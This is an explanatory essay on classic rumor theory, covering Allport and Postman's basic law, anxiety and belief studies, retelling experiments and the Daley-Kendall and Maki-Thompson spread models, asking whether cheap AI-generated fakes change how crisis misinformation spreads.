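# Does classic rumor theory predict how misinformation spreads when fakes cost nothing to make?

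## What rumor theory claims, and what it means for fakes to be free

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on through informal channels such as conversations, group chats and social media posts. Psychologists have studied rumors since at least 1902, when the German psychologist William Stern had people pass a story down a chain and found that it got shorter. The field's best-known theory came out of the Second World War. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumors spread in the United States that the fleet had been destroyed and that the government was afraid to admit the damage. To explain such waves of rumors, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman argued that rumors grow when a matter is important and the evidence about it is unclear. Later researchers added that anxious people pass on more rumors.

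Rumors about wars and disasters now often come with a picture or video, and since the early 2020s almost anyone has been able to generate one with software in minutes for almost no money. Whether classic rumor theory still describes how such material spreads depends on what the theory claims and what exactly has become cheap.

### Rumors, misinformation and three kinds of false picture

Researchers use "rumor" for claims that can be true or false, though in everyday speech "only a rumor" means "probably false". *Rumors on the Agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on crisis communication, defines a rumor as a claim made by people who lack secure evidence for it. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) follows the French scholar Jean-Noël Kapferer, who defined it as information that officials have not yet confirmed or denied. By Kapferer's definition, a claim stops being a rumor as soon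 as a ministry denies it, even if nobody trusts the ministry. In a war, where the ministry is a party to the dispute, the broader notion of an unverified claim works better.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. One video can be misinformation, disinformation and a rumor at once. An intelligence service that posts a fake missile strike is spreading disinformation, while a woman who forwards the video to her brother because she is frightened for him is passing on a rumor. Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, describe how their team at the University of Washington switched from "rumor" to "misinformation" after 2016 and later switched back, because people responding to a fast-moving claim can call it a rumor before anyone has established whether it is true or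 what its author intended.

Because of that choice of word, data on misinformation can only partly test a theory of rumor. Fact-checkers mostly publish on claims that turn out false, so their files hold few rumors that proved correct, such as the neighbor's warning about a rising river.

False crisis pictures come in three main kinds, which differ in how someone made them.

Recycled media are authentic images or video presented as showing a different event, place or time. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, users shared footage of the 2015 warehouse explosions in Tianjin, China, and claimed it showed a Russian attack. Such material is labeled "miscaptioned" or "out of context" in some datasets.

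Edited media are authentic images or video that someone has digitally altered. The usual example is a picture of a shark swimming along a flooded highway. Someone cut the shark out of a photograph of a great white following a kayak and pasted it into a street scene. People had already shared the picture during earlier storms when it spread in 2017 as a photo of Houston during Hurricane Harvey.

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI generates. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. US share prices dipped for a few minutes before the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

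The same division appears in Chrysidis's (2026) data from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrective notes that become public once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The dataset also has an "other" category, which any such scheme needs because some items, such as video game footage passed off as combat, are neither authentic recordings of an event nor the output of an AI model.

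In each of these cases the rumor is the claim, and the picture is offered as evidence for it. The shark picture is just a curiosity until someone attaches the rumor, "This is Houston, right now." The classic theory is about claims and the people who want to know whether they are true, and it deals little with the pictures offered as evidence.

### The basic law of rumor

Allport and Postman called their central claim the basic law of rumor. In the wording of their 1947 book, which the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani quotes in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned times the ambiguity of the evidence:

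R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor. Importance, i, is how much the matter affects the people who hear the rumor. Ambiguity, a, is how much the available evidence leaves unsettled about what happened. The sign ~ means "varies with", and the law specifies no units.

Most of the content is in the multiplication. If importance and ambiguity simply added up, a grave matter would breed rumors even with every fact on the table. In a product, a zero on either side means no rumor at all. Jahanbakhsh-Nagadeh, Feizi-Derakhshi and colleagues (2020), in *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors*, give two everyday cases. Who won a presidential election matters to nearly everyone, but once the result is out a rumor about it has nowhere to go. A rumor about bank rates, however murky, leaves people cold if they have no money in a bank. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the difference looks like this:

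| Situation | i | a | i × a | i + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dam upstream may fail, and officials are silent | 9 | 8 | 72 | 17 |
| Engineers inspect the same dam and publish what they found | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The election result is out and everyone accepts it | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Bank rates may change, and the listener has no savings | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The two factors also amplify each other. One more point of ambiguity adds 9 to the product when importance is 9, but only 2 when importance is 2. An unclear video from a city under bombardment should therefore set off far more talk than an equally unclear one from a football ground.

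The same topic can also score differently for different people. Jahanbakhsh-Nagadeh and colleagues point out that bank employees already know the rates, so a rumor that grips ordinary savers isn't ambiguous to the employees. Their election example needs the same qualification, because an announced result removes the ambiguity only for people who trust those announcing it, as the aftermath of the November 2020 US election showed.

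Allport and Postman had seen this problem themselves. In a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), they traced ambiguity to several conditions. News may fail to arrive, as it did for isolated troops. Conflicting reports may arrive, none more credible than another. Or people may not believe the official news, even when it is clear. Allport and Postman explained the Pearl Harbor rumors this way, saying that many Americans doubted the administration's candor and suspected the censors. AI-generated video doesn't stop news from arriving, but it can add conflicting reports and give people a reason to distrust the genuine ones.

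In 1953 the psychologist A. Chorus proposed dividing by a third term, the audience's critical ability: R ~ i × a / c. Doubling c from 1 to 2 would halve R in the first row of the table from 72 to 36. Fine and colleagues still use this version, though they concede that all three quantities are hard to measure.

Allport and Postman adapted the law from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions of social events, not from rumor data. They took an idea about how a person forms a forecast and applied it to how a crowd passes on a story, which is a considerable step. In their 1945 paper they presented the result as something "we now know". Shibutani was more cautious, saying that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship but that the formula did name the important variables.

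The claim that importance and ambiguity multiply is also hard to test because researchers usually measure both with ratings, and an 8 on a rating scale isn't necessarily twice a 4. Slightly stretching or compressing the scales can make a product look like a sum. The two differ clearly only when importance or ambiguity is near zero, so the most informative cases are grave matters with no ambiguity left and very ambiguous matters that concern nobody.

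### Anxiety, belief and the demand for news

The formula R ~ i × a leaves out emotion. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow regarded this and the vagueness of "importance" as its main gaps. In 1991 he proposed a revision in which rumors arise and spread through a combination of four conditions: people are generally uncertain, the outcome is personally relevant to them, they are anxious, and they believe the story or at least find it credible.

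Anxiety here means apprehension about a possible bad outcome, and it can be either a lasting trait or a response to a situation. Uncertainty is similar to ambiguity, but it is a state of the person looking at the evidence rather than a property of the evidence, so two people can watch the same clip and only one of them be in doubt.

In the encyclopedia entry *Rumors*, the psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo illustrates the four conditions with a badly handled factory layoff. Management says little, so employees are full of questions. Their jobs are at stake, which makes the matter both relevant and frightening. If they already distrust the managers, they find the ugliest explanations easiest to believe. DiFonzo writes that people in such a situation talk first to find out what is going on, but that they also pass on rumors to please the listener, or to feel better about their own side by running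 down another. Somebody who shares a picture of the enemy's burning tanks to cheer up friends may have no question in mind, so that kind of sharing doesn't depend on ambiguity.

Rosnow qualified the fourth condition by adding that when people are intensely anxious, they check less carefully whether what they pass on makes sense. So in the middle of a crisis, when most of the false pictures appear, belief should have the least effect on what people share.

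Shibutani's *Improvised News* (1966) starts with a public that needs to know something, whereas Allport and Postman's laboratory work started with a message passed along a chain of people. When the demand for news exceeds what newspapers and broadcasters supply, people pool what they have seen and heard, propose explanations and drop the ones that do not fit. In this account, rumor is the news they improvise together. Censorship and storms that bring down the lines both encourage rumor, because they cut the supply of news while demand stays high or rises.

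On this view, rumor is a form of group problem-solving, and its quality depends on how excited people are. Shibutani held that in mild excitement, people use their established networks, weigh reports critically and settle on reasonably accurate versions. In a catastrophe, strangers form new channels, people judge reports less critically, and the content shifts toward the prevailing mood. In his account, bored people also pass on stories for entertainment without believing them.

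Allport and Postman, Rosnow, and Shibutani would all expect a great deal of rumor in a bombed city with its phones down. Their theories are harder to reconcile on what a convincing fake does. If it contradicts other reports, it raises ambiguity, and the basic law implies more rumor. But a sharp, well-framed video can also look like the answer people were waiting for. In Shibutani's terms, it would then count as a counterfeit supply of news, and those who accept it might stop asking. Neither theory predicts which effect is larger.

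### What has become free

Fabrication cost is the money, time and skill needed to make one more convincing fake. It excludes whatever is needed to get the fake seen or believed. It also excludes the cost of developing the tools, because an image generator is very expensive to build but the next image costs its user close to nothing.

Generative AI has, in particular, made it easier to fake pictures of things no camera recorded. Reusing an old clip with a new caption was always easy, but it can't show a named bridge collapsing on a named day if no similar footage exists. Someone with editing software, the skill to use it and a few hours could make such a picture, within limits. Synthetic media removed the need for that skill and time. This matters less for the effort it saves than because people can now fake whatever they can describe, instead of relying on existing footage.

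Rumors could draw on easily obtained evidence long before these tools existed. Spiro and Starbird retell the Seattle windshield scare of 1954, when drivers in Bellingham, Washington, noticed pits in their windshields, and within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were reporting the same damage. A frightening explanation spread with the reports, that fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests had caused the pits. Nobody had to fabricate evidence, because the pits had most likely been there for years, and each driver who went out to look found them on their own car.

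A finished fake must still be distributed, noticed and believed. Distribution is the closest to free, since posting has cost almost nothing since social media began, but a posted video may reach very few people. An account with forty followers still needs a bigger account, a recommendation algorithm or a network of bought profiles to spread its video further. Viewers' time does not grow with the number of videos, so each new fake competes for attention with other fakes and with everything genuine.

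Belief is probably the hardest to produce. Fine and colleagues describe listeners as judging both whether a claim is plausible, given what they already think about the world, and whether the person telling it is credible. Realistic images help with neither if the event is absurd and the account is unknown. Shibutani was similarly skeptical of planted rumors, because whoever leaks a story into an informal network loses control of it, and it ends up as whatever the target group finds plausible. Exploiting rumors already in circulation, or staging events that lent them credibility, seemed to work better. Staged events once had to be physically acted out, but a generated video can show an event that never took place. This is the best reason to suspect that cheap fabrication might also make people easier to convince, at least until they learn to discount video.

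How much difference free fabrication makes depends on how much of the total cost went to making fakes. Suppose an organized campaign spends $500 on making a fake and $5,000 on promoting it. If the fake becomes free, the total cost falls by about 9 percent. But suppose a lone poster spends nothing on promotion and puts out a hundred different clips, hoping that one catches on. At $500 a clip, that would have cost $50,000, and now it costs almost nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers can agree that fakes have become cheap and still disagree about whether a larger supply matters.

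The basic law has no term for any of these costs. Read strictly, it implies that making fakes free changes the amount of rumor only if it changes how important a matter is to people or how ambiguous the evidence looks to them.

### Six predictions

Taken together, the classic theories yield six predictions that data on false crisis media can bear on.

1. The volume of rumor follows importance and ambiguity. It should be highest where a grave event meets poor information, and fall away if either is missing. "Volume" can mean the number of different rumors or the number of times people repeat them, and cheap fabrication could raise the first without moving the second.

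2. Anxiety raises transmission. Anxious people should pass on more than calm ones, and the same people should pass on more when a situation frightens them. This is Rosnow's addition, and it concerns fear of a bad outcome; anger and glee are different emotions, though on a screen they can produce the same repost.

3. People pass on rumors they believe more than rumors they doubt. Rosnow's rider about intense anxiety and Shibutani's bored storytellers both mark conditions under which the link should weaken.

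4. Retelling shortens and sharpens a story. From experiments in which people described a picture down a chain, Allport and Postman concluded that details drop out (they called this leveling), that the few survivors gain prominence (sharpening), and that the story bends toward what the tellers already expect (assimilation). A reposted video does not lose detail in this way, because the platform copies the file. If the prediction applies to it at all, it applies to the captions.

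5. Rumors fade when the matter is settled or loses importance. Once a question has an answer, as Shibutani put it, "what had been news becomes history." Decay is the fall in a rumor's circulation after its peak. Recurrence, the return of a rumor after it had died down, fits the theory if a new event has made the old claim important and uncertain again, and is harder to explain if nothing has changed.

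6. Credible refutation lowers belief. DiFonzo holds that denials work, and work best when they come from a source that people consider honest and well placed to know. Shibutani thought them usually ineffective, since a rumor that has developed at all must already be plausible to those who tell it. Even a successful refutation cuts circulation only to the extent that people were sharing the rumor because they believed it.

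## Experiments and field studies of rumor before the internet

Rumors are hard to study because nobody knows in advance where one will start. Before social media platforms recorded who reposted what, researchers mostly either started a rumor in a school, club or laboratory and watched where it went, or arrived after an event such as a murder or flood and asked people what they had heard and whom they had told. Planting a rumor let researchers control the conditions, but they usually did it in small groups and could not ethically frighten people much. Studies of real crises covered people who had good reason to be afraid, but they relied on unreliable memories, and researchers tended to visit only the places where a rumor had broken out.

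### Importance and ambiguity

The best early test of whether an issue's importance affects the spread of rumor took place in a girls' school. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) had the principal abruptly remove four students from class, and they planted a rumor connecting the girls with some missing examinations. The real reason for the removal was unclear to nearly everyone. Students passed on the planted rumor far more, and came up with far more new rumors of their own, when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant.

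This supports the basic law's claim about importance, but it doesn't show that importance and ambiguity multiply. Ambiguity was high in every group compared, so adding the two would also predict more rumor where the issue was more important. To test whether they multiply or add, someone would have to tell another set of students exactly why the four girls had left and see whether the rumors stopped even where the issue was important.

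Other researchers studied who hears a rumor. Shibutani's *Rumor* describes how Leon Festinger and his associates studied a rumor in a 1940s housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. It had reached 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five and 28 percent of other residents. Parents of small children also meet one another often, so they might have heard more of any rumor. But Festinger's group got a similar result in another project, where they planted a cheerful rumor that one of the project's activities was about to receive national publicity. That rumor reached mostly people who had taken a prominent part in the activity.

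When researchers asked people to rate a rumor's importance, the results were less consistent. Steele, Smith and McBroom (1999), in *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*, review the findings, including some in which people were more inclined to spread rumors they did not consider important. They suggest that people are more careful with serious stories than with trivial ones because anyone who passes on a serious story that turns out to be false risks other people's resentment.

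People may also rate the importance of a story when Allport and Postman meant the importance of its subject. A student can think that a murder on campus matters enormously but find a story about the killer's car trivial, so a low rating for the story is a poor test of the law. Ratings collected after a rumor has spread can also mislead, since a person who has already told six friends about something may prefer to describe it as no big deal. The law therefore looks better in studies where the researchers could observe whom a matter affected, such as parents in the case of a nursery school, than in studies that relied on ratings.

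Researchers rarely manipulated ambiguity directly. Steele and colleagues cite a 1991 review by Rosnow for the finding that people pass on more rumors when a situation is more uncertain, but much of the other evidence concerns what people believed, not what they repeated. In 1945, Floyd Allport (Gordon's brother) and Milton Lepkin published a survey on wartime rumors that officials were wasting rationed goods or taking them for themselves. Donovan's *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (2007), a critical history of rumor research, reports their conclusion that poor access to accurate information led people to believe such stories much more directly than hardship did. But Shibutani notes that, in the same survey, people who thought rationing was unfair or had been inconvenienced by shortages also accepted the rumors more readily. Ignorance and grievance both played a part, and a survey taken at one time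 can't separate their effects well.

Allport and Postman found another piece of evidence almost by accident. On February 20, 1942, they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent said they were. Three days later President Roosevelt gave a radio speech to deny the rumors. Allport and Postman then asked a comparable group the same question, according to their 1945 paper, which Schramm reprinted. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with roughly 44 percent of those who knew what Roosevelt had said. Students who followed the speech may have trusted the president more to begin with, so it may have changed fewer minds than the gap suggests. The first survey clearly shows that publishing the facts had not removed the ambiguity, because two thirds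 of the students rejected official figures that were already out.

### Anxiety and belief

Rosnow added anxiety to the theory partly because of a very small experiment. In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) used a standard questionnaire, the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, to pick out four groups of eight people, some groups high in anxiety and others low. She told one member of each group, chosen using data on the group's social ties, a rumor about an issue that concerned the group. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more often. Afterwards, the groups rated their issues as about equally important, so Anthony concluded that importance did not explain the difference.

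The 32 people in this experiment didn't act independently, because nobody can pass on a rumor that never reached them. One talkative member could make a whole group seem prone to spreading rumors. It is therefore safer to treat the sample as four groups than as 32 people. If two groups were anxious and two calm, both anxious groups would spread the rumor more than both calm ones one time in six by chance alone. Anthony also sorted people by a lasting trait, so the anxious groups may have differed from the calm ones in other ways, such as how much time their members spent together.

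Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, dealt with that last problem by making people anxious. They asked 24 college students to retake an exam orally. While waiting their turn, half of the students watched a classmate fail the oral test, and the other half went over easy sample questions. Those who had seen the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. They also repeated them less accurately, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

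Because the experimenters created the anxiety, this is better evidence than Anthony's that anxiety causes people to talk. But the students who watched a classmate fail also learned that the test was hard, which made any information about it more valuable. Those who saw sample questions knew better what to expect. The two groups therefore probably differed in importance and ambiguity as well as in anxiety. Frightening situations nearly always raise all three, so separating their effects would take a more artificial experiment.

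Walker and Beckerle also found that students repeated rumors that raised anxiety just as often as rumors that lowered it. If that is right, frightened people want to talk about the threat and will repeat a reassuring story as readily as an alarming one. With 12 students on each side, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. Walker got a different result a few years later. In *The Virulence of Dread Rumors* (1991), he and a colleague, Blaine, planted rumors at a college, some promising students something pleasant and others something unpleasant. The unpleasant ones, which rumor researchers call dread rumors, spread more. The students in that study were going about their ordinary lives, not waiting for an exam they expected to fail, so perhaps bad news spreads more than good news mainly among people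 who are not yet worried.

Fear is also only one of the emotions in wartime rumor, and not the most common. In 1942 Robert Knapp, a student of Gordon Allport's, sorted 1,000 rumors from around the United States. He classed 66 percent as expressing hostility toward some group, 25 percent as fear and 2 percent as wishes. The other 7 percent fell outside these categories. People said that the Army was throwing away whole sides of beef, and that the Russians were greasing their guns with American butter. Knapp counted different rumors, not how often people repeated each one, and the mix varies from war to war. Donovan mentions a study of the Nigerian civil war of 1967–70 in which most rumors were wishful and relatively few were hostile. Allport and Postman thought that passing on a rumor relieved anger in much the same way as it relieved fear. If so, a theory that considers only anxiety does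 not account for most of the rumors Knapp collected.

Rosnow and his colleagues asked people on university campuses about rumors, in one study during a faculty labor dispute and in a later one after the murder of a student. People said they had been more likely to pass on the rumors they trusted. This fits the third prediction, that belief raises transmission, but the evidence is self-reported, and few people readily admit to spreading a story they thought was false.

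The most careful work in this tradition appeared when the web was already widespread. In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2006) studied rumors after a college student died suddenly of meningitis and during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Earlier researchers had mostly compared one person with another, but Pezzo and Beckstead concentrated on how the same person treated different rumors. The difference matters if, for example, a nervous student passes on nearly everything she hears and her calm roommate passes on almost nothing. Comparing the two would suggest that frightening rumors spread because they frighten people, even if the nervous student repeats harmless rumors just as freely and the fear that a particular rumor arouses has little to do with it.

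In both studies belief had a strong effect. How anxious a rumor made people typically had no overall effect, although in the sniper study their anxiety about the situation as a whole did predict what they passed on. Anxiety mattered more in combination with belief. In simplified form, the analysis is

transmission = b₀ + b₁ × belief + b₂ × anxiety + b₃ × (belief × anxiety)

so each additional point of belief changes transmission by b₁ + b₃ × anxiety. Rosnow had suggested that intensely anxious people pay less attention to whether a story makes sense. If so, b₃ should be negative, and belief should count for less as anxiety rises. Pezzo and Beckstead found the opposite. Belief had its strongest effect on the most frightening rumors.

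Rosnow could reply that he meant anxious people, whereas this interaction concerns frightening rumors, and a calm person can still find one story terrifying. The result also makes intuitive sense, because if you believe that a sniper is watching a particular gas station, you call your sister to warn her, but if you don't believe it, you would only scare her for nothing. For false crisis media, the result would mean that a convincing picture matters most when the event is frightening, whereas on Rosnow's account an unconvincing one might spread nearly as well.

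### What happens to a story as people retell it

In their laboratory experiments, Allport and Postman showed an audience a slide of a dramatic scene, such as a battle or a subway car, while six or seven volunteers waited next door. The first volunteer came in, stood out of sight of the screen, and listened to someone describe the picture in about twenty details. The first volunteer repeated this description to the second, who repeated it to the third, and so on, while the audience compared each version with the slide. More than forty groups took part, including students, Army trainees, hospital patients, teachers and police officials.

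In the 11 experiments from which Allport and Postman drew their curve, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, so about six of the original twenty would remain. Most of the loss came early, and the last two versions in a chain resembled each other more than any earlier pair did. The surviving details changed to fit expectations. An ambulance truck in the battle scene was carrying explosives, but volunteers usually said it was carrying medical supplies. They described a subway train standing at a station as moving, and a single Black man in one picture as "four" or "several". Sometimes an odd word lasted to the end simply because it was odd, as when a whole chain of people reported that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy.

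Allport and Postman acknowledged that their laboratory experiment differed from real rumor. Their volunteers were trying to be accurate, had no personal stake in the story, repeated it within moments, stood in front of an audience, and couldn't ask questions. Allport and Postman argued that all these conditions except the ban on questions made the laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors, and that distortion would therefore be worse outside the laboratory.

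Allport and Postman's own control experiments complicate that argument, because volunteers gave on average twice as many details without an audience. If the same was true at the end of a chain, people talking in private would keep about 60 percent of the details rather than 30. This estimate is rough, because they do not say whether the doubling held at every step. Still, some of the 70 percent loss probably reflects the discomfort of reciting in front of an audience.

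The ban on questions is a more serious problem. Outside the laboratory, a listener can ask "Who told you that?" or get a second version from somebody else. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine points out in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* (2007) that people often pass a rumor on as a question, hoping that someone will confirm it. In the South Pacific during the Second World War, Theodore Caplow found that many reports became more accurate as they spread among American soldiers. Soldiers checked what they heard, dropped details that officials had denied, and stopped listening to men who had been wrong before. When errors did occur, they tended to involve numbers. Schachter and Burdick saw no distortion in the rumor they had planted at the girls' school.

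Differences in the length of what people had to remember explain part of this disagreement. The school rumor was a single claim about some missing exams, and Allport and Postman themselves found that a short statement is likely to survive intact. Their chains measure how quickly people drop details from a long description until it is short enough to remember. Many crisis rumors, such as "the dam has broken", are that short from the beginning.

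Real rumors can also grow. In 1951 Warren Peterson and Noel Gist described the rumors that followed the murder of a 15-year-old babysitter. People continued to suspect a man who had employed her, but they added stories about his absence from a party, his marriage and what the police were supposedly holding back. DeFleur (1962) reviewed the literature in *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor* and concluded that shrinking was common in laboratory chains, whereas spontaneous rumors in the field more often grew. Shibutani thought both could happen to the same rumor, because each item may get shorter while the number of items increases.

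A few years later the sociologist H. Taylor Buckner tried to explain why some rumors become more accurate as they spread and others less. He argued that people correct a rumor if they know something about the subject or have reason to be suspicious, but not if they lack that knowledge or badly want to believe it. Volunteers in laboratory chains, by contrast, are told only to relay the message. If Buckner is right, the same claim should be distorted at different rates in a group chat of engineers and in one of frightened strangers.

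In later chain experiments, people passed on a claim more reliably than their doubts about it, a loss that matters even for very short rumors. The Kellogg School of Management describes work by David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Zakary Tormala in which people passed along a message that a restaurant was using worm meat in its burgers. A first speaker might think the story was probably false, but listeners further down the chain had no way of knowing that. The online counterpart would be somebody who posts a video with the words "can't confirm this" and sees others repost it without those words.

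Treadway and McCloskey (1989), in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance*, traced how later writers had misreported Allport and Postman's experiment, citing it as proof that racial stereotypes make eyewitnesses misremember what they saw. The volunteers in the chain had only heard somebody describe the picture.

### Whether people create the ambiguity themselves

All of these studies treat ambiguity as preceding the rumor. Officials stay silent, or the telephone lines go down, and people fill the gap with talk. Donovan argues that the order is often reversed, and that the people talking frequently create the ambiguity themselves, even when good information is available, because the uncertainty is useful to them.

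Some of her evidence comes from the American riots of the late 1960s. Terry Ann Knopf, who studied the rumors that accompanied them, thought incidents looked ambiguous largely because the two sides were already hostile. People are more likely to disagree about what happened in a scuffle between a policeman and a teenager if each side already expects the worst of the other. During the same period, a rumor clinic in Detroit took calls from worried residents. Although there were plenty of real incidents to exaggerate, the vast majority of callers reported general fears.

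Donovan's second example is the 1969 story that Paul McCartney had died in a car crash three years earlier and that the Beatles had replaced him with a double. McCartney was alive and could deny it. Barbara Suczek, who studied the episode, found that believers and skeptics settled into opposing camps, whereas Shibutani's theory would lead us to expect them to work together toward an answer. She also found that believers took denials as further signs of a cover-up.

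Donovan also followed arguments about crime stories in internet newsgroups of the 1990s. In one story, kidnappers at Disneyland seized a small child, shaved his head and changed his clothes within minutes. When skeptics asked for evidence, believers often answered that nobody could know how many children had disappeared this way. Donovan calls this "protective uncertainty", because it makes the claim impossible to check. Other believers replied that the warning was worth passing on whether or not the event had happened. One woman had posted a story about abductors luring women with a fake pizza commercial. She couldn't see why anyone would object to reminding women that predators exist.

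If Donovan is right about this, two of the six predictions are doubtful. Belief would matter less than it seems, because people will share a warning they only half believe. Better information also wouldn't reliably reduce rumor, because some people would find a reason to keep the question open.

Defenders of the older view have several answers, the simplest of which concerns Donovan's choice of cases. She mostly studied urban legends, which she defines partly by their long lives and their resistance to debunking. Anyone who selects stories that have survived a century of refutation will find that refutation doesn't work on them. In the same issue of the journal *Diogenes*, Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia's *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007) discusses a different kind of case, the rumors that followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when people's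 lives and health were in danger. People in a flooded city had real reasons to be uncertain, as did the girls in Schachter and Burdick's school, where the experimenters had deliberately created an uncertain situation.

Allport and Postman could add that their notion of ambiguity already covered people who distrust official news, as many Americans did after Pearl Harbor. That would reconcile the law with the McCartney case. But if ambiguity includes any doubt that people choose to entertain, a researcher who finds a rumor can always find ambiguity to go with it, and no rumor can disprove the law. Testing the law then requires measuring ambiguity before the rumor spreads or among people who have not heard it, which few early researchers did.

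The two accounts can also both be true. An event leaves people uncertain, they start a rumor, and the rumor gives them new reasons to doubt the official version.

The fifth prediction, that rumors fade once a matter is settled, fits Donovan's material least well. The kidnapping story she discusses goes back to panics about "white slavery", the forced prostitution of abducted women, in 1880s Britain. In 1969 it circulated in the French city of Orléans as a rumor that Jewish shopkeepers were drugging young women in their fitting rooms. After a public campaign against the rumor, residents told researchers there was no smoke without fire. By the 1990s the victims in the story were small children in American shopping malls. Throughout, the story picked up no details from the few real abductions that made the news, so new events can't easily explain why it kept returning.

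Allport and Postman observed that wartime rumors subsided as Americans came to trust their news services, and that as victory approached, nearly all the remaining rumors were about the end of the fighting. However, they gave no weekly counts, and hardly anyone could track the rise and fall of a rumor before the internet. The war was also going better as rumors subsided, so people had less to fear.

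### The state of the evidence when the internet arrived

The best-supported of the six predictions were that people spread rumors about things that affect them and that they prefer to spread rumors they believe. Researchers found the effect of importance in a school and two housing projects, although ratings of importance gave mixed results. The effect of belief appeared in Rosnow's campus studies and again when Pezzo and Beckstead compared how the same person treated different rumors. Donovan's half-believers are a partial exception, but they are mostly people passing on warnings, and a false alarm seems to do them little harm.

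The evidence that anxiety helps rumors spread was weaker than its reputation suggested. Several studies found a link, but Anthony's used four groups and Walker and Beckerle's used 24 students, and the studies measured different things. An anxious temperament, a frightening situation and a frightening rumor may each have a separate effect. The frightening situation has the most convincing support, from the oral exam and sniper shooting studies, and is also the closest to what people experience in a war or a disaster.

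The case that ambiguity drives rumor was plausible but incomplete, and nobody had shown that ambiguity multiplies with importance. Laboratory chains had repeatedly demonstrated leveling, but only for long descriptions that people had to repeat from memory. The prediction about decay had barely been tested. Internet-era researchers such as Spiro and Starbird still used uncertainty and significance, from the basic law, to assess which unverified claims might go viral. Unlike Allport and Postman, they had a time-stamped record of each public post.

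## Models of rumor spread and arguments about cheap fakes

In 1964, decades before researchers had time-stamped records of posts, the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall described one way a rumor could die out in *Epidemics and Rumours*, a short letter in *Nature*. They published a full account of their model a year later. In the model, a rumor dies out even if nobody refutes it and the question behind it stays unanswered.

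Some researchers expect generative AI to increase the spread of misinformation because cheaper fakes will mean more of them. Others think there was always plenty of misinformation, and that its spread is limited by what people want to see and how much time they have.

### Ignorants, spreaders and stiflers

Daley and Kendall divided a population into three groups. Ignorants have not heard the rumor, spreaders are passing it on, and stiflers know it but no longer pass it on. People meet in pairs at random. When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader. When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler, because people lose interest in telling others what they already know. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

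In a 1973 textbook, Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson described a simpler version in which spreaders phone people at random and stop when they reach somebody who already knows the rumor. In the version that later researchers call the Maki–Thompson model, only the caller stops, and a spreader who answers the phone carries on. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) points out that in the textbook itself both spreaders stopped. In *Rumours and Errours*, Hayes (2005) describes programming the textbook's rule by accident and finding that 28 or 29 percent of people never heard the rumor, rather than the published 20 percent.

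Both models resemble the standard model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The main difference is that infected people recover on their own, while spreaders stop only when they meet someone who already knows the rumor. Hayes compares this to a cure that spreads by contact, as the disease does.

### Why one person in five never hears the rumor

*The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) notes that the Daley–Kendall and Maki–Thompson models lead to the same equations in a large population. Two spreaders meet half as often in the Daley–Kendall model as one spreader calls another in the Maki–Thompson model, but each meeting stops two people from spreading the rumor instead of one. It is therefore enough to analyze the Maki–Thompson phone calls.

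Let x be the share of people who are ignorant and y the share who are spreaders. Each spreader makes one call per unit of time. The call reaches an ignorant with probability x and someone who already knows with probability 1 − x. Every successful call uses up one ignorant, so

dx/dt = −xy

Every successful call also adds a spreader, and every failed call removes one:

dy/dt = xy − (1 − x)y = (2x − 1)y

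Spreaders therefore multiply until half the population has heard the rumor, and after that their number falls. Dividing the second equation by the first gets rid of time:

dy/dx = −2 + 1/x

At the start almost everyone is ignorant and almost nobody is spreading, so x = 1 and y = 0. Integrating from there gives

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

The rumor is over when no spreaders are left. Setting y to 0 gives ln x = −2(1 − x), or

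x = exp(−2(1 − x))

One solution is x = 1, which describes a rumor that never spread. The other is x ≈ 0.203, so about a fifth of the population never hears the rumor. The same equation shows that y peaks at 1 − ln 2 when x is one half, so about 31 percent of people are spreading the rumor at once. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak in both models, with their random meetings and calls, approaches this value as the population grows.

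A shorter calculation also gives the 20 percent. Each person who hears the rumor accounts for two calls, the one that told them and the failed one that made them stop. In a population of N people, if a share x never hears the rumor, spreaders make about 2(1 − x)N calls. Each call misses a given person with probability 1 − 1/N, so the probability that every call misses that person is about exp(−2(1 − x)). This probability is also the share of people who never hear the rumor, so x = exp(−2(1 − x)).

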